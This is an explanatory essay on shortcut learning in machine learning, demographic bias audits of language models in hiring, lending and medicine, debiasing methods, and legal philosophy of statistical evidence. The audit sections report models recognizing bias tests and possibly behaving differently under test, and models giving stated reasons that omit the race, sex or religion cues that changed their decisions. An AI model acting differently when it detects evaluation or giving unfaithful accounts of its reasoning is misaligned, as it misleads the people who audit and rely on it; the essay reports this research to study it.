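The network that trained to completion got every training image right, including the exceptions, but this helped little with new exceptions. It had evidently memorized many of the exceptions in the training set. The penalty and the early stop both make memorizing harder, and the networks trained with either one mostly did not learn the exceptions.

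The same thing happened with a network that had to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network was right 94.8 percent of the time overall but 41.1 percent in the group where it did worst.

### Why a good test score doesn't reveal the problem

Developers usually test a model on examples that they set aside at random before training, so the test contains the same shortcuts in the same proportions as the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the images, so a model that misclassifies 40 percent of them loses only half a percentage point of overall accuracy. A model that used only the background would score 95 percent on such a test, but 50 percent in a place where half of each kind of bird were in front of water.

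D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, the shortcut improves the test score. They cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would do worse on the test. But there will be no ink if the model is used on patients before a doctor has seen them.

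In other cases, the model could have scored just as well without the shortcut. Suppose every waterbird in the data appeared against water and every landbird against land. A model that used only shape and a model that used only the background could both get a perfect score, and no test on the same kind of data could distinguish them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on such a test.

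The model a developer gets may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such choices, for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language and medical records. In all four areas, models that tied on the ordinary test differed when the researchers changed the data in ways that matter in practice. A developer can check for this by training several models with different seeds and comparing them on altered data. Disagreement shows that the ordinary test did not determine how the models would behave, but models that agree may still all be using the same shortcut.

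An easier check is to hide the intended feature and see whether a model can still succeed. For example, researchers found that models could often judge whether one sentence contradicted another from only one of them. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, similarly trains models on the articles' metadata alone. If such a model does well, a high score on that collection is poor evidence that another model can recognize false claims.

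### Group membership that nobody entered

A model can use a person's group as a shortcut even when nobody has told it what that group is. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. Given one chest X-ray from a patient of a particular race and one from a patient of another race, the networks correctly identified the first patient's X-ray 91 to 99 percent of the time. The figure was 87 to 96 percent for chest CT scans and 81 percent for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from such images.

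Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone gave 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 65 percent. Removing the information about bone density made little difference, and a ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The networks even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible. An earlier study of 1,296 X-rays had reached only 66 percent, possibly because it used networks adapted from ones trained on other data.

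A hospital can't remove race from an X-ray the way an employer can delete a name from a résumé, because nobody knows which features of the image reveal it. But a network that can work out a patient's race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for signs that networks use demographic information. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, each to recognize one of three conditions or to identify patients with nothing wrong, then measured how well each network's internal features predicted the patient's age, race and sex. Networks whose features predicted these better also tended to have larger differences between groups in how often they missed disease. Among networks trained to identify healthy patients, the correlation for age was 0.82, and the gaps between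 age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. These correlations suggest that the networks used demographic information as a shortcut, although something else about the networks could have affected both measures.

Several repair methods almost closed the gaps on other X-rays from Boston. Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States, comparing 16 combinations of task and demographic trait. In five of these, the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

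One neural network learned to identify healthy patients from X-rays taken at Stanford, where it wrongly cleared ill men and ill women about equally often. In Boston, its error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women. A hospital that relied on the developer's own fairness test would not have known to expect this gap.

On average, the networks with the least demographic information in their features were the fairest in new hospitals, ahead of those with the smallest gaps between groups in the hospitals where they were trained. The best repair method trains a network to produce features that make it harder for a second network to predict the patient's group.

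The problem persists in later models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a large general-purpose model for chest X-rays missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and that its gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists who read X-rays for comparison. *Drop the shortcuts* reports some success with altering the training images, which made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

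### What happens when only the name changes?

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, and its developers then train it further to give acceptable answers. Researchers audit these models the same way Italian car insurers were audited, by submitting two applications that differ only in a name or another demographic cue.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. A field experiment with large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favored women, by up to 5.8 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a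 preference for women in all five models it tested on Japanese résumés.

Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training caused the reversal, but they didn't test this. If they are right, training meant to remove one bias may have produced the opposite one, and the models did not simply copy a correlation from internet text.

The gap can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the candidate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models to avoid bias and found gaps below 2 points when the prompt was simple. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared when they added a real company's name, location and culture description, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. These gaps always favored Black and female candidates. Deleting the company's statements about diversity made little difference.

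In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each, changing only the neighborhood's minority population and relative income figures to those of a mostly White area nearby with a similar income. Three of the four small models they tested denied the original version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the original applications and 34.0 percent of the altered ones. Lenders had denied all the original applications, so the gap might be different among stronger applicants.

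Llama-3.1-8B also had the strongest preference for Black names of any model in the hiring study by Gao and colleagues. A model's bias for or against a group evidently depends on the task, so a bias measured in one task may not appear in another.

Models also give different medical advice depending on a patient's demographics. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for others, and recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Qwen, a Chinese model, suggested less need for pain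 medication in women. A difference in advice isn't always an error, because a patient's sex or ethnicity can be medically relevant.

### Why do the audits disagree?

The strongest evidence against large effects comes from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and changed only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction either.

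Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any name did, or more. When the researchers asked the models what a request with nearly identical candidates had been for, 89 percent of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Mixing candidates of different quality largely disguised the purpose, and Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on those cases.

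As they point out, earlier studies differ in models, applications, cues and questions all at once, so one can't tell from their results which difference matters. Their own study used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding realistic context, and Agarwal and colleagues put the neighborhood's minority share directly in the prompt. Names alone may therefore have little effect on recent models in simple tests, while other cues and settings still have a large one. An employer can't determine this from published averages and would have to audit the exact model and prompt it uses.

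### Do the stated reasons mention the cue?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning in the settings where they had found gaps, and looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. They found no reasoning that acknowledged race or sex.

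*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, looking for influences that the models' explanations rarely mention. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances, one of which mentioned a minority religion. It approved one and rejected the other, describing the same level of debt as acceptable in one answer and a serious obstacle in the other. Across 2,500 applications, mentioning a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, the model's explanations mentioned religion only 12.4 percent of the time.

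The models differ a good deal in how often their answers mention a given concept. One concept related to race appeared in 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers and 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. Grok's answers sometimes called a loan applicant's background irrelevant, but this doesn't prove that the background had no effect.

Models can also treat applicants unequally in the reasons they give for a denial. Agarwal and colleagues had their models choose from the standard codes that US lenders use to explain a denial. When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version. This was true even of Mistral-7B, which denied the two versions almost equally often. Applicants use these reasons to decide what to fix before they apply again, so two people with the same finances could get different lists of things to fix.

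The models give plausible reasons for their answers, but the experiments show that some of these reasons are false. A loan officer who reads only one answer would find nothing wrong with it, because the inconsistency appears only when someone changes the cue and runs the application again.

### Telling the model to ignore the cue

The easiest remedy for a language model is to instruct it not to be biased, but such instructions are unreliable. A request for gender neutrality had no meaningful effect on the Japanese résumés. In the mortgage study, instructions against bias sometimes made the gap larger, even when they included an explicit direction to ignore the neighborhood.

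Deleting a cue to a candidate's group works better if it is the only one. Removing the name from the Japanese résumés eliminated nearly all the preference for women. But when Karvonen and Marks used anonymous résumés that mentioned a college, models favored candidates from historically Black colleges. An employer could delete the college too, but would lose information about the candidate's education.

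### Training on the rare cases

One option for developers who can retrain a model is to give rare groups more weight. If all four groups in Waterbirds count equally, the average error from relying on the background rises from 5 percent to 50. The shape rule from the earlier example still has an error of 10 percent, so training then favors shape.

Worst-group training goes further and replaces the average with

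error to minimize = error in whichever group has the highest error

By this measure, the background rule scores 100 percent and the shape rule scores 10 percent. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on classifying birds, hair color and pairs of sentences, where words such as "never" are a shortcut for spotting a contradiction. They tuned each method separately, so their figures for ordinary training differ slightly from those above.

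| Accuracy in the worst group | Ordinary training | Rare groups weighted more | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair color | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Worst-group training reduced overall accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. It also has to keep the network from memorizing the exceptions, for example by ending training early, because a network that has memorized every training image has almost no error left to correct in any group. Without such a limit, worst-group training achieved 41.1 percent accuracy on the worst group for hair color, the same as ordinary training.

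Both methods require developers to know the shortcut in advance and to label the group of every training example. The labels can be rough. Sagawa and colleagues grouped photographs by whether the person wore lipstick, instead of by sex, and by four irrelevant traits. The worst group's accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct labels and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

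### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network combines the features that earlier layers have detected. A network that relies on the background may still have learned to detect shapes, in which case developers can keep its features and retrain only the last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Retraining one layer takes little compute, and they need group labels only for the small set. But it can't help if the network never learned the right features.

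Repairs can also fail if the exceptions change. For example, a model that has learned to recognize ducks on land may not recognize gulls on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests repaired models on rare groups whose members differ from those in training. On colored images of handwritten digits, last-layer retraining lost much of its benefit. On Waterbirds, most repair methods became noticeably less accurate when the rare groups contained a different mix of species.

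### Looking for links that stay the same

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization in 2019, applying the idea behind invariant prediction to neural networks. Developers don't have to name the shortcut, but they need training data from several settings. The method looks for features that the same last layer can use equally well in every setting. If 95 percent of waterbirds are on water in one region and 80 percent in another, the best weight for the background differs between the regions, so the method should reject the background as a feature.

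But if the figure is 95 percent in both regions, the background passes the test. Memorizing is a problem here too, because a network that gets every training image right does equally well in every setting, whichever features it uses. Such methods also did no better than ordinary training in Nastl and Hardt's experiments.

### Removing a concept from inside the model

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove race and gender from models while they were running. As a model reads text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, that roughly corresponds to race. They then changed every list of numbers, *v*, to

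new v = v − (position of v along u − midpoint) × u

If texts about one group have an average position of 4 and texts about the other average 2, this moves every text's position to 3 and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. They did the same for gender.

The method reduced gaps in interview rates in four models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when a résumé hinted at race only by mentioning a college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

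Developers have to know which concept to remove, and they need example texts and access to the model's internal numbers. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually lacks that access. The experiments covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, so they don't show how well the method would work for age or disability.

### Changing only the cue

An employer who can't see inside a model can still run paired tests like the ones in the audits. These tests find problems but don't fix them, and someone has to think of a cue before testing for it.

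Researchers have begun to automate that step. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications and suggest traits that might affect a decision. Their program then added or removed each trait in hundreds or thousands of applications and tested whether decisions changed, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of traits. Besides biases involving race and gender, it found that one model favored candidates who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it. To check the program, the researchers gave a model 40 biases to hide and 40 to state openly. The program found 34 of the hidden biases and correctly classified all 40 of the open ones as stated.

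*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests a similar idea on sound recordings with planted shortcuts. Its method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts models had learned and raised no false alarms.

A paired test can go wrong if the two versions differ in more than the cue. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 percent of the suggested traits because adding or removing them also changed something else. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the Black and White names had been on different applications. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

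### Who decides that a correlation is spurious?

Sagawa and colleagues knew that the background was a shortcut because they had built the correlation between bird and background into the dataset, but the images themselves don't show this. A birdwatcher who sees a dark shape on a distant lake is right to think it is probably a duck, and a model that will only process pictures from the same lakes and forests should use the background too. The correlation becomes a problem when someone uses the model where the background no longer predicts the type of bird, such as in a zoo.

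The exceptions aren't enough to identify the shortcut either. Waterbirds is unusual because a bird's appearance always matches its label, while the background matches only 95 percent of the time. In lending and medicine, no input predicts the outcome perfectly, so every correlation has exceptions, including those that will continue to hold.

Automated methods still depend on judgment. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to suggest patterns in a text that aren't logically necessary for the task, and then tests whether a classifier depends on them. The language model may misclassify which patterns are necessary. Arcuschin and colleagues leave the user to decide which influences are legitimate. In their tests, two models approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone. To decide whether that influence is legitimate, a lender would have to know whether informal writers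 default more often and whether that would still be true of next year's applicants.

Removing a group trait from a model is sometimes a mistake. Yang and colleagues point out that sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model should take sex into account to the extent that it affects that risk. But race may be linked to disease through poverty, and that link can differ between cities and change over time.

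In a photograph of a mole, a ring of ink and an irregular border both appear as dark pixels that often accompany cancer. A dermatologist knows that doctors draw the ink, so only the border will still be there when the model examines a patient no doctor has seen.

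## Can a group statistic justify a judgment about one person?

An insurer that charges a young man more claims only that men like him crash more often, while a court that holds him responsible for a crash claims that he caused it. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a group statistic could ever be enough to support a claim like the court's.

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid and the rest had climbed over the fence. The organizers, who issued no tickets, sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent, and a civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Yet it seems wrong for him to lose. If he lost, the organizers could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, and 499 of them would pay twice.

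Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* gives examples with higher probabilities. The last column of the table shows the level of confidence lawyers usually associate with each legal standard.

| Case | Probability | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest one of 80 people at a concert that sold 10 seats | 87.5% | Arrest: 30–60% |
| A taxi hits a woman in a town where one company runs 75% of the taxis | 75% | Civil claim: over 50% |
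| A spoiled DNA test points to one of two possible fathers | 90% | Paternity: 65–75% |
| 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and prosecutors charge one of the 100 | 99% | Criminal conviction: 90–95% |

The probability is high enough in every case, but most people feel that the evidence isn't good enough. Suppose instead that the two taxi companies are the same size, and a witness who gets colors right 70 percent of the time says the taxi was red. The victim would probably win, although the probability is lower than in the table. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) uses a similar witness in the best-known version of the puzzle, in which a person harmed by a bus tries to show that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. That example comes from a real case of 1945, recounted in Thomson (1986), in which a Mrs. Smith sued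 over harm caused by a bus on Main Street and lost. Her evidence was that the defendant had the only franchise for a bus line on that street.

Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, thinks statistics should be enough for a verdict. The main purpose of a trial is to find out what happened, and a court that disregards good evidence harms victims. The size of that harm varies greatly between cases. Ruling for every spectator at the rodeo produces 501 mistakes and ruling against every spectator produces 499, so the statistic hardly improves accuracy. In the prison yard, acquitting everyone frees 99 guilty prisoners, while convicting everyone punishes one innocent prisoner.

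### Two drivers

Would it help to know why a group statistic holds? Suppose a car kills a pedestrian at night and drives off. The only two cars on the road were driven by a 25-year-old man and a 40-year-old woman. In 2022, US men in their twenties were in five times as many fatal crashes per mile as women aged 30 to 59. If the same ratio holds for causing such crashes, the odds are five to one that the man did it, a probability of 83 percent. Suppose researchers also know exactly why the rates differ, including how much is due to speeding, alcohol and lack of practice. Should a court hold the man liable?

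### Evidence with a causal link to the fact

Thomson argues that evidence against a person must have a causal connection to what the person did. The crime may cause the evidence, as when a burglar leaves fingerprints. The evidence may point to a cause of the crime, such as a gambling debt that gave someone a motive to steal. Or one thing may cause both, as when a man's rage leads him to insult a police officer and later attack a passerby. A red taxi causes a witness to believe she saw one, but a company's share of the market has no such connection to a particular accident. Thomson thinks a causal connection gives the court a kind of guarantee.

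Knowing the mechanism may supply a causal connection, but Gardiner shows that the evidence can still seem too weak when there is one. If youth makes men drive too fast, the driver's youth could have caused the crash, as a debt can cause a theft. In an example Gardiner borrows from the philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann, Oppy walks past a concert, sees crowds getting in without paying and joins them. The large number of gatecrashers helped to cause his offense, yet a court that knew only the number would have no better case against him than against anyone else in the hall. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, adds that a prisoner's conduct affects the statistic from the prison yard, because if he had not joined in, there would have been 98 attackers.

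A causal connection also exists only if the accused person caused the harm. If the woman hit the pedestrian, the man's youth didn't cause the accident. To check whether the connection exists, the court must first find out who hit the pedestrian, which it can't learn from research on young men in general. Taken literally, Thomson's account implies that nobody can have individualized evidence against an innocent person, even when an honest witness mistakenly identifies them.

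### Evidence that depends on the truth

Enoch and colleagues replace the causal connection with a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same.

Knowing what causes the difference in crash rates does not make the rates sensitive in this sense. Even if the woman hit the pedestrian, the crash rate for men of his age is still five times the rate for women of hers, and the causal explanation is still correct. A recorder in the man's car that registered an impact at the right place and time would be sensitive evidence, because it would probably have registered nothing if he had not hit anyone.

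Sensitivity doesn't separate the cases perfectly. Gardiner points out that the result of the spoiled DNA test probably does depend on who the father is, yet it still seems inadequate. Conversely, a suspect who often visited the victim would have left fingerprints in the house whether or not he committed the crime. A false belief also can't be sensitive, so every wrongful conviction would fall short of the standard of proof, even one based on excellent but misleading evidence. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend the account against counterexamples and question a rival condition called safety, which requires that the belief be true in similar situations where the person would hold it on the same basis.

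Even if sensitivity explains the intuition, courts may have no reason to care about sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues accept this, and in a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they recall insisting from the start that their explanation did not vindicate the intuition. They justify the courts' practice by appeal to incentives, which Enoch and Fisher also discuss in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*. A spectator who will lose in court whether or not he pays has little reason to pay.

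Gardiner replies that this holds only when the harm will happen whatever the person does. Most accidents would not happen if the driver took care, so the 25-year-old still has a good reason to slow down. The incentive argument fits the woman better, since a court that relied on crash rates would always blame the man. But most accidents leave other evidence, such as a dented car, so she can't count on the court having only the statistics.

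### Errors that need explaining

In the philosopher Martin Smith's account, evidence gives "normic support" to a conclusion if, given the evidence, the conclusion would normally be true, so that an error would need a special explanation. If a witness says the bus was blue and it was red, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a lie. No such explanation is needed if a court convicts the one prisoner who stood by the wall, because everyone knew that one prisoner had stood there. "Normally" means more than "usually" here, since a lottery ticket usually loses, but a win wouldn't mean that the draw had malfunctioned.

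Some mechanisms, such as cut brake lines, would meet this condition. A car with cut brake lines will normally fail to stop, and we would want an explanation if it did stop. But the mechanism that makes fatal crashes more common among young men does not make them normal, since very few men in their twenties are in one in any given year. If the 25-year-old turned out to be innocent, we would not need an explanation.

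Gardiner is sympathetic to this approach but objects that Smith's definition lets irrelevant facts count as support. Grass is normally green whatever polar bears' paws are like, so under the definition, facts about their paws support the claim that grass is green. Gardiner also uses the approach to explain why police stops based on demographics are insulting. If suspecting someone means thinking that a person like them would normally be committing a crime, then stopping someone only because of their group condemns the whole group.

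Enoch and colleagues object that a mistaken verdict does the same damage whether or not the mistake needs explaining. Gardiner answers that a court wrongs an innocent person if all it can say afterward is that some verdicts are bound to be wrong. But an innocent defendant would presumably prefer a 1 percent risk of an error that needs no explanation to a 15 percent risk of one that does.

### Ruling out the alternatives

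Sarah Moss and, in later work, Gardiner focus on the possibilities that a court must rule out before it reaches a verdict. The crash rates leave open the obvious possibility that the woman hit the pedestrian. A witness who saw the man's car hit the pedestrian rules that out, unless there is some reason to doubt the witness. Moss also proposes a moral "rule of consideration", under which people forming beliefs about someone should often keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the statistics. Knowing the mechanism behind a group's crash rate doesn't remove this possibility, because some young men are careful drivers.

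Moss treats legal proof as a kind of knowledge, so in a civil case the jury has to know that the defendant is probably liable. Krauss replies that Moss gives no good reason to think that defendants have a right to this. Under model instructions from several US appeals courts, juries only have to decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. Moss's account also needs a rule for which possibilities a court has to take seriously. If it has to take seriously the 17 percent chance that the woman hit the pedestrian, it isn't obvious why it may set aside the 30 percent chance that a 70 percent reliable witness is wrong.

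Lawsuits over toxic chemicals are a real test of these accounts, because courts accept group statistics in them. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, explains that a plaintiff has to prove "general causation", that the chemical can cause the disease, and "specific causation", that it caused this plaintiff's disease. Many courts look for a doubling of risk. In one Texas case, the court imagined a disease that affects 6 in 1,000 people who don't take a drug. The share of users' cases that the drug causes is then roughly

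(rate among users − rate among others) ÷ rate among users

If 9 in 1,000 users get the disease, the share is 3/9, or 33 percent. It passes 50 percent only when more than 12 in 1,000 users get it.

To prove specific causation, a doctor usually examines the patient's history and rules out other plausible causes. A worker who blames asbestos for his lung cancer has a harder case if he also smoked heavily. Sridharan argues that this evidence is still statistical and fails the causal, sensitivity and normic tests. The doctor would give the same testimony even if a very rare cause had produced the disease. In Sridharan's view, courts accept the testimony because the expert answers the court's question directly and the defense can challenge the answer. In the bus case, jurors would have to assume for themselves that the company's buses used that street, that no out-of-town bus was passing through,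 and that the company's drivers were no more careful than others.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Sridharan also thinks an expert's testimony about market share would not be enough. The doctor seems to be ruling out relevant alternatives. The plaintiff proves a mechanism at the group level, then adds facts about one patient that rule out the main competing explanations. A court could approach the case of the two drivers in the same way. Research on young men would be a reasonable start, but the court would also want to know whether the woman's car was damaged.

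### Do the moral stakes change what we should believe?

Moral encroachment is the view that the evidence needed to justify a belief depends partly on how morally bad it would be to be wrong. Rima Basu discusses a waiter who relies on accurate statistics to conclude that a Black diner will leave a poor tip. Basu argues that such a belief can wrong the diner even if the waiter serves him well.

Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, applies a similar idea to courts. She compares a yard in which 95 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard with a case resting on a witness who is 85 percent reliable. In her view, a court may treat a question as settled only if new evidence is unlikely to change its estimate much and the remaining chance of error is small enough given the stakes. In the prison case, learning that a prisoner is a pacifist could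 drastically change the estimate that the prisoner is guilty.

The stakes can be put into a formula. If a wrongful conviction is *k* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when

probability of guilt > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

If *k* is 5, the court needs 83 percent, and if *k* is 24, it needs 96 percent. A witness who is 85 percent reliable would then be enough in the first case, but a 95 percent statistic would not be enough in the second.

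Bolinger argues that *k* should be larger for the statistic because using statistics about a lasting group exposes the same people to wrongful verdicts again and again. Members who know this may avoid public places or contact with officials, so the rule harms even those who never go on trial. A witness's mistakes usually affect different people each time. But if witnesses misidentify Black men more often than others, Black men can make the same complaint about eyewitness evidence. People have less reason to complain if the evidence comes from something they chose to do, such as freely signing a false confession.

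On this view, knowing the mechanism would help only a little. It could make the estimate for the 25-year-old more stable, but he can't choose his age or sex, and the mistakes would still fall on young men. Unlike members of most groups that face discrimination, however, young men will eventually leave the group.

Peter Tillers, who criticized the appeal court's decision about the heroin courier Charles Shonubi, considers objections to such statistics wishful thinking about what evidence can be like. Bolinger replies that a court has to distribute its errors fairly as well as keep them few. That is a good reason for a rule of evidence, but it doesn't fully explain the original puzzle. A higher threshold of proof can rule out a 95 percent probability, but many people would still object to convicting a prisoner because 999 of 1,000 took part.

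### Gendler's dilemma

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at a Washington club, and a woman asked him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black people in such a club may well have been staff. Tamar Gendler uses the story to argue that people in a racially divided society must either take account of such correlations, and so sometimes insult someone, or disregard relevant evidence.

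Moral encroachment offers a solution. On this view, the insult raises the amount of evidence the woman needed, so she made a mistake in reasoning as well as in manners. Evidentialists, who think only evidence bears on what people should believe, reply that the stakes affect what she should do. She could have thought the man was probably an attendant and still asked him politely whether he worked there.

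Evidentialists can also deny that her evidence supported the belief, and Gardiner has argued that in such cases it often doesn't. According to Franklin, all the club's attendants wore uniforms and he did not. Once someone has noticed a man's clothes, his race adds almost no evidence about whether he works there, so the uniform screens off race. The dilemma remains only when the group label is the best evidence available.

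### What does it mean to treat someone as an individual?

Many people would make a simpler objection to the case against the young driver, which is that a court should judge him as an individual. Philosophers disagree about what that requires.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. On this view, an insurer that considers a customer's sex along with everything else it can easily find out treats him as an individual. Benjamin Eidelson thinks it means respecting people's autonomy, partly by giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used it. A record of speeding would then deserve attention because the driver chose to speed. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What it means to respect individuality*, object that this can't explain how judging an infant by its group could wrong the infant,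 who has made no such choices. Religion is also partly a choice, but a doctor shouldn't diagnose people by their religion.

In Liu and Liang's own account, mechanisms matter most. They regard evidence as individualized if we can reasonably believe that the mechanism behind the statistical link applies to this person. Suppose 90 percent of the Buddhists in some population have a disease, and John, a Buddhist, tests negative on a test that is 90 percent reliable. They think the test should take priority over the group statistic because it works through a mechanism in John's body and his religion doesn't.

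Of 1,000 such Buddhists, 900 have the disease and 100 don't, and 90 people in each group will test negative. Half the people with a negative result are therefore ill, and a doctor who relied mainly on the test would wrongly send them home. Giving the base rate little weight, as Liu and Liang say Bayesian statisticians often do, makes sense when the base rate is uncertain, but this one is well established.

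On their account, the date a young driver got his license counts as individualized evidence about him, but his sex does not. Every new driver lacks practice, so an insurer can reasonably believe that inexperience raises the risk for any particular one. But men seem to claim more often mainly because they drive farther, and the insurer can't assume that a particular man does.

Liu and Liang accept that, on their account, race would be individualized evidence of a person's income if racial discrimination determined what everyone earned. This is uncomfortable because a good enough causal explanation could turn a racial generalization into evidence about an individual, even though that person would have at least as much reason to complain as without the explanation. Liu and Liang add that counting race as evidence in this way would not make the discrimination itself just.

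### Schauer's reply

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that purely individualized evidence exists. Liu and Liang describe a flower seller who takes two strangers for a couple because he hears the man say "sweetie", though the man is on the phone to his daughter. The seller's evidence is about this man, but it supports his guess only because people usually save such words for partners. Eyewitness evidence also relies on a generalization about how often witnesses are right.

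Chiao makes the same point about bail. A judge who considers a defendant's drug use, job and manner in court relies on generalizations just as much as an algorithm that uses age, sex and the alleged crime. The main difference may be that someone has tested the algorithm's generalizations.

Schauer is right that courts can't avoid generalizing, but some generalizations are more useful than others for finding out what happened. Knowing that witnesses with a clear view are usually right helps a court interpret a report that resulted from the accident, whereas knowing that young men crash more helps it estimate what was likely before the accident.

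Erin Beeghly has also questioned whether failing to treat people as individuals is what makes stereotyping wrong. Her 2025 book, *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, considers a range of possible wrongs instead of assuming that every case has the same fault. This fits the examples here, since the woman at the club overlooked better evidence and the waiter may not have had any.

### What people do with base rates

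Psychologists have tested whether people share the intuitions behind these arguments. In a problem made famous by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 percent of a city's cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A cab hits someone at night, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says it was Blue. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly identify 12 Blue cabs but mistake 17 Green ones for Blue, so the probability that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or 41 percent. People usually answer about 80 percent, ignoring the base rate.

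In another version, the companies are the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85 percent of accidents. The correct answer is still 41 percent, yet people now give the base rate more weight. The new figure makes Green drivers seem reckless, which would cause accidents, whereas the number of cabs seems to be only a fact about the city.

Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum argued in 2007 that people reason well about probabilities when they can fit the numbers into a causal model. For example, people do better on a problem about a cancer test if they learn that harmless cysts cause the false alarms. Krynski and Tenenbaum attributed many apparent failures to use base rates to people not seeing where a number belongs in the causal model.

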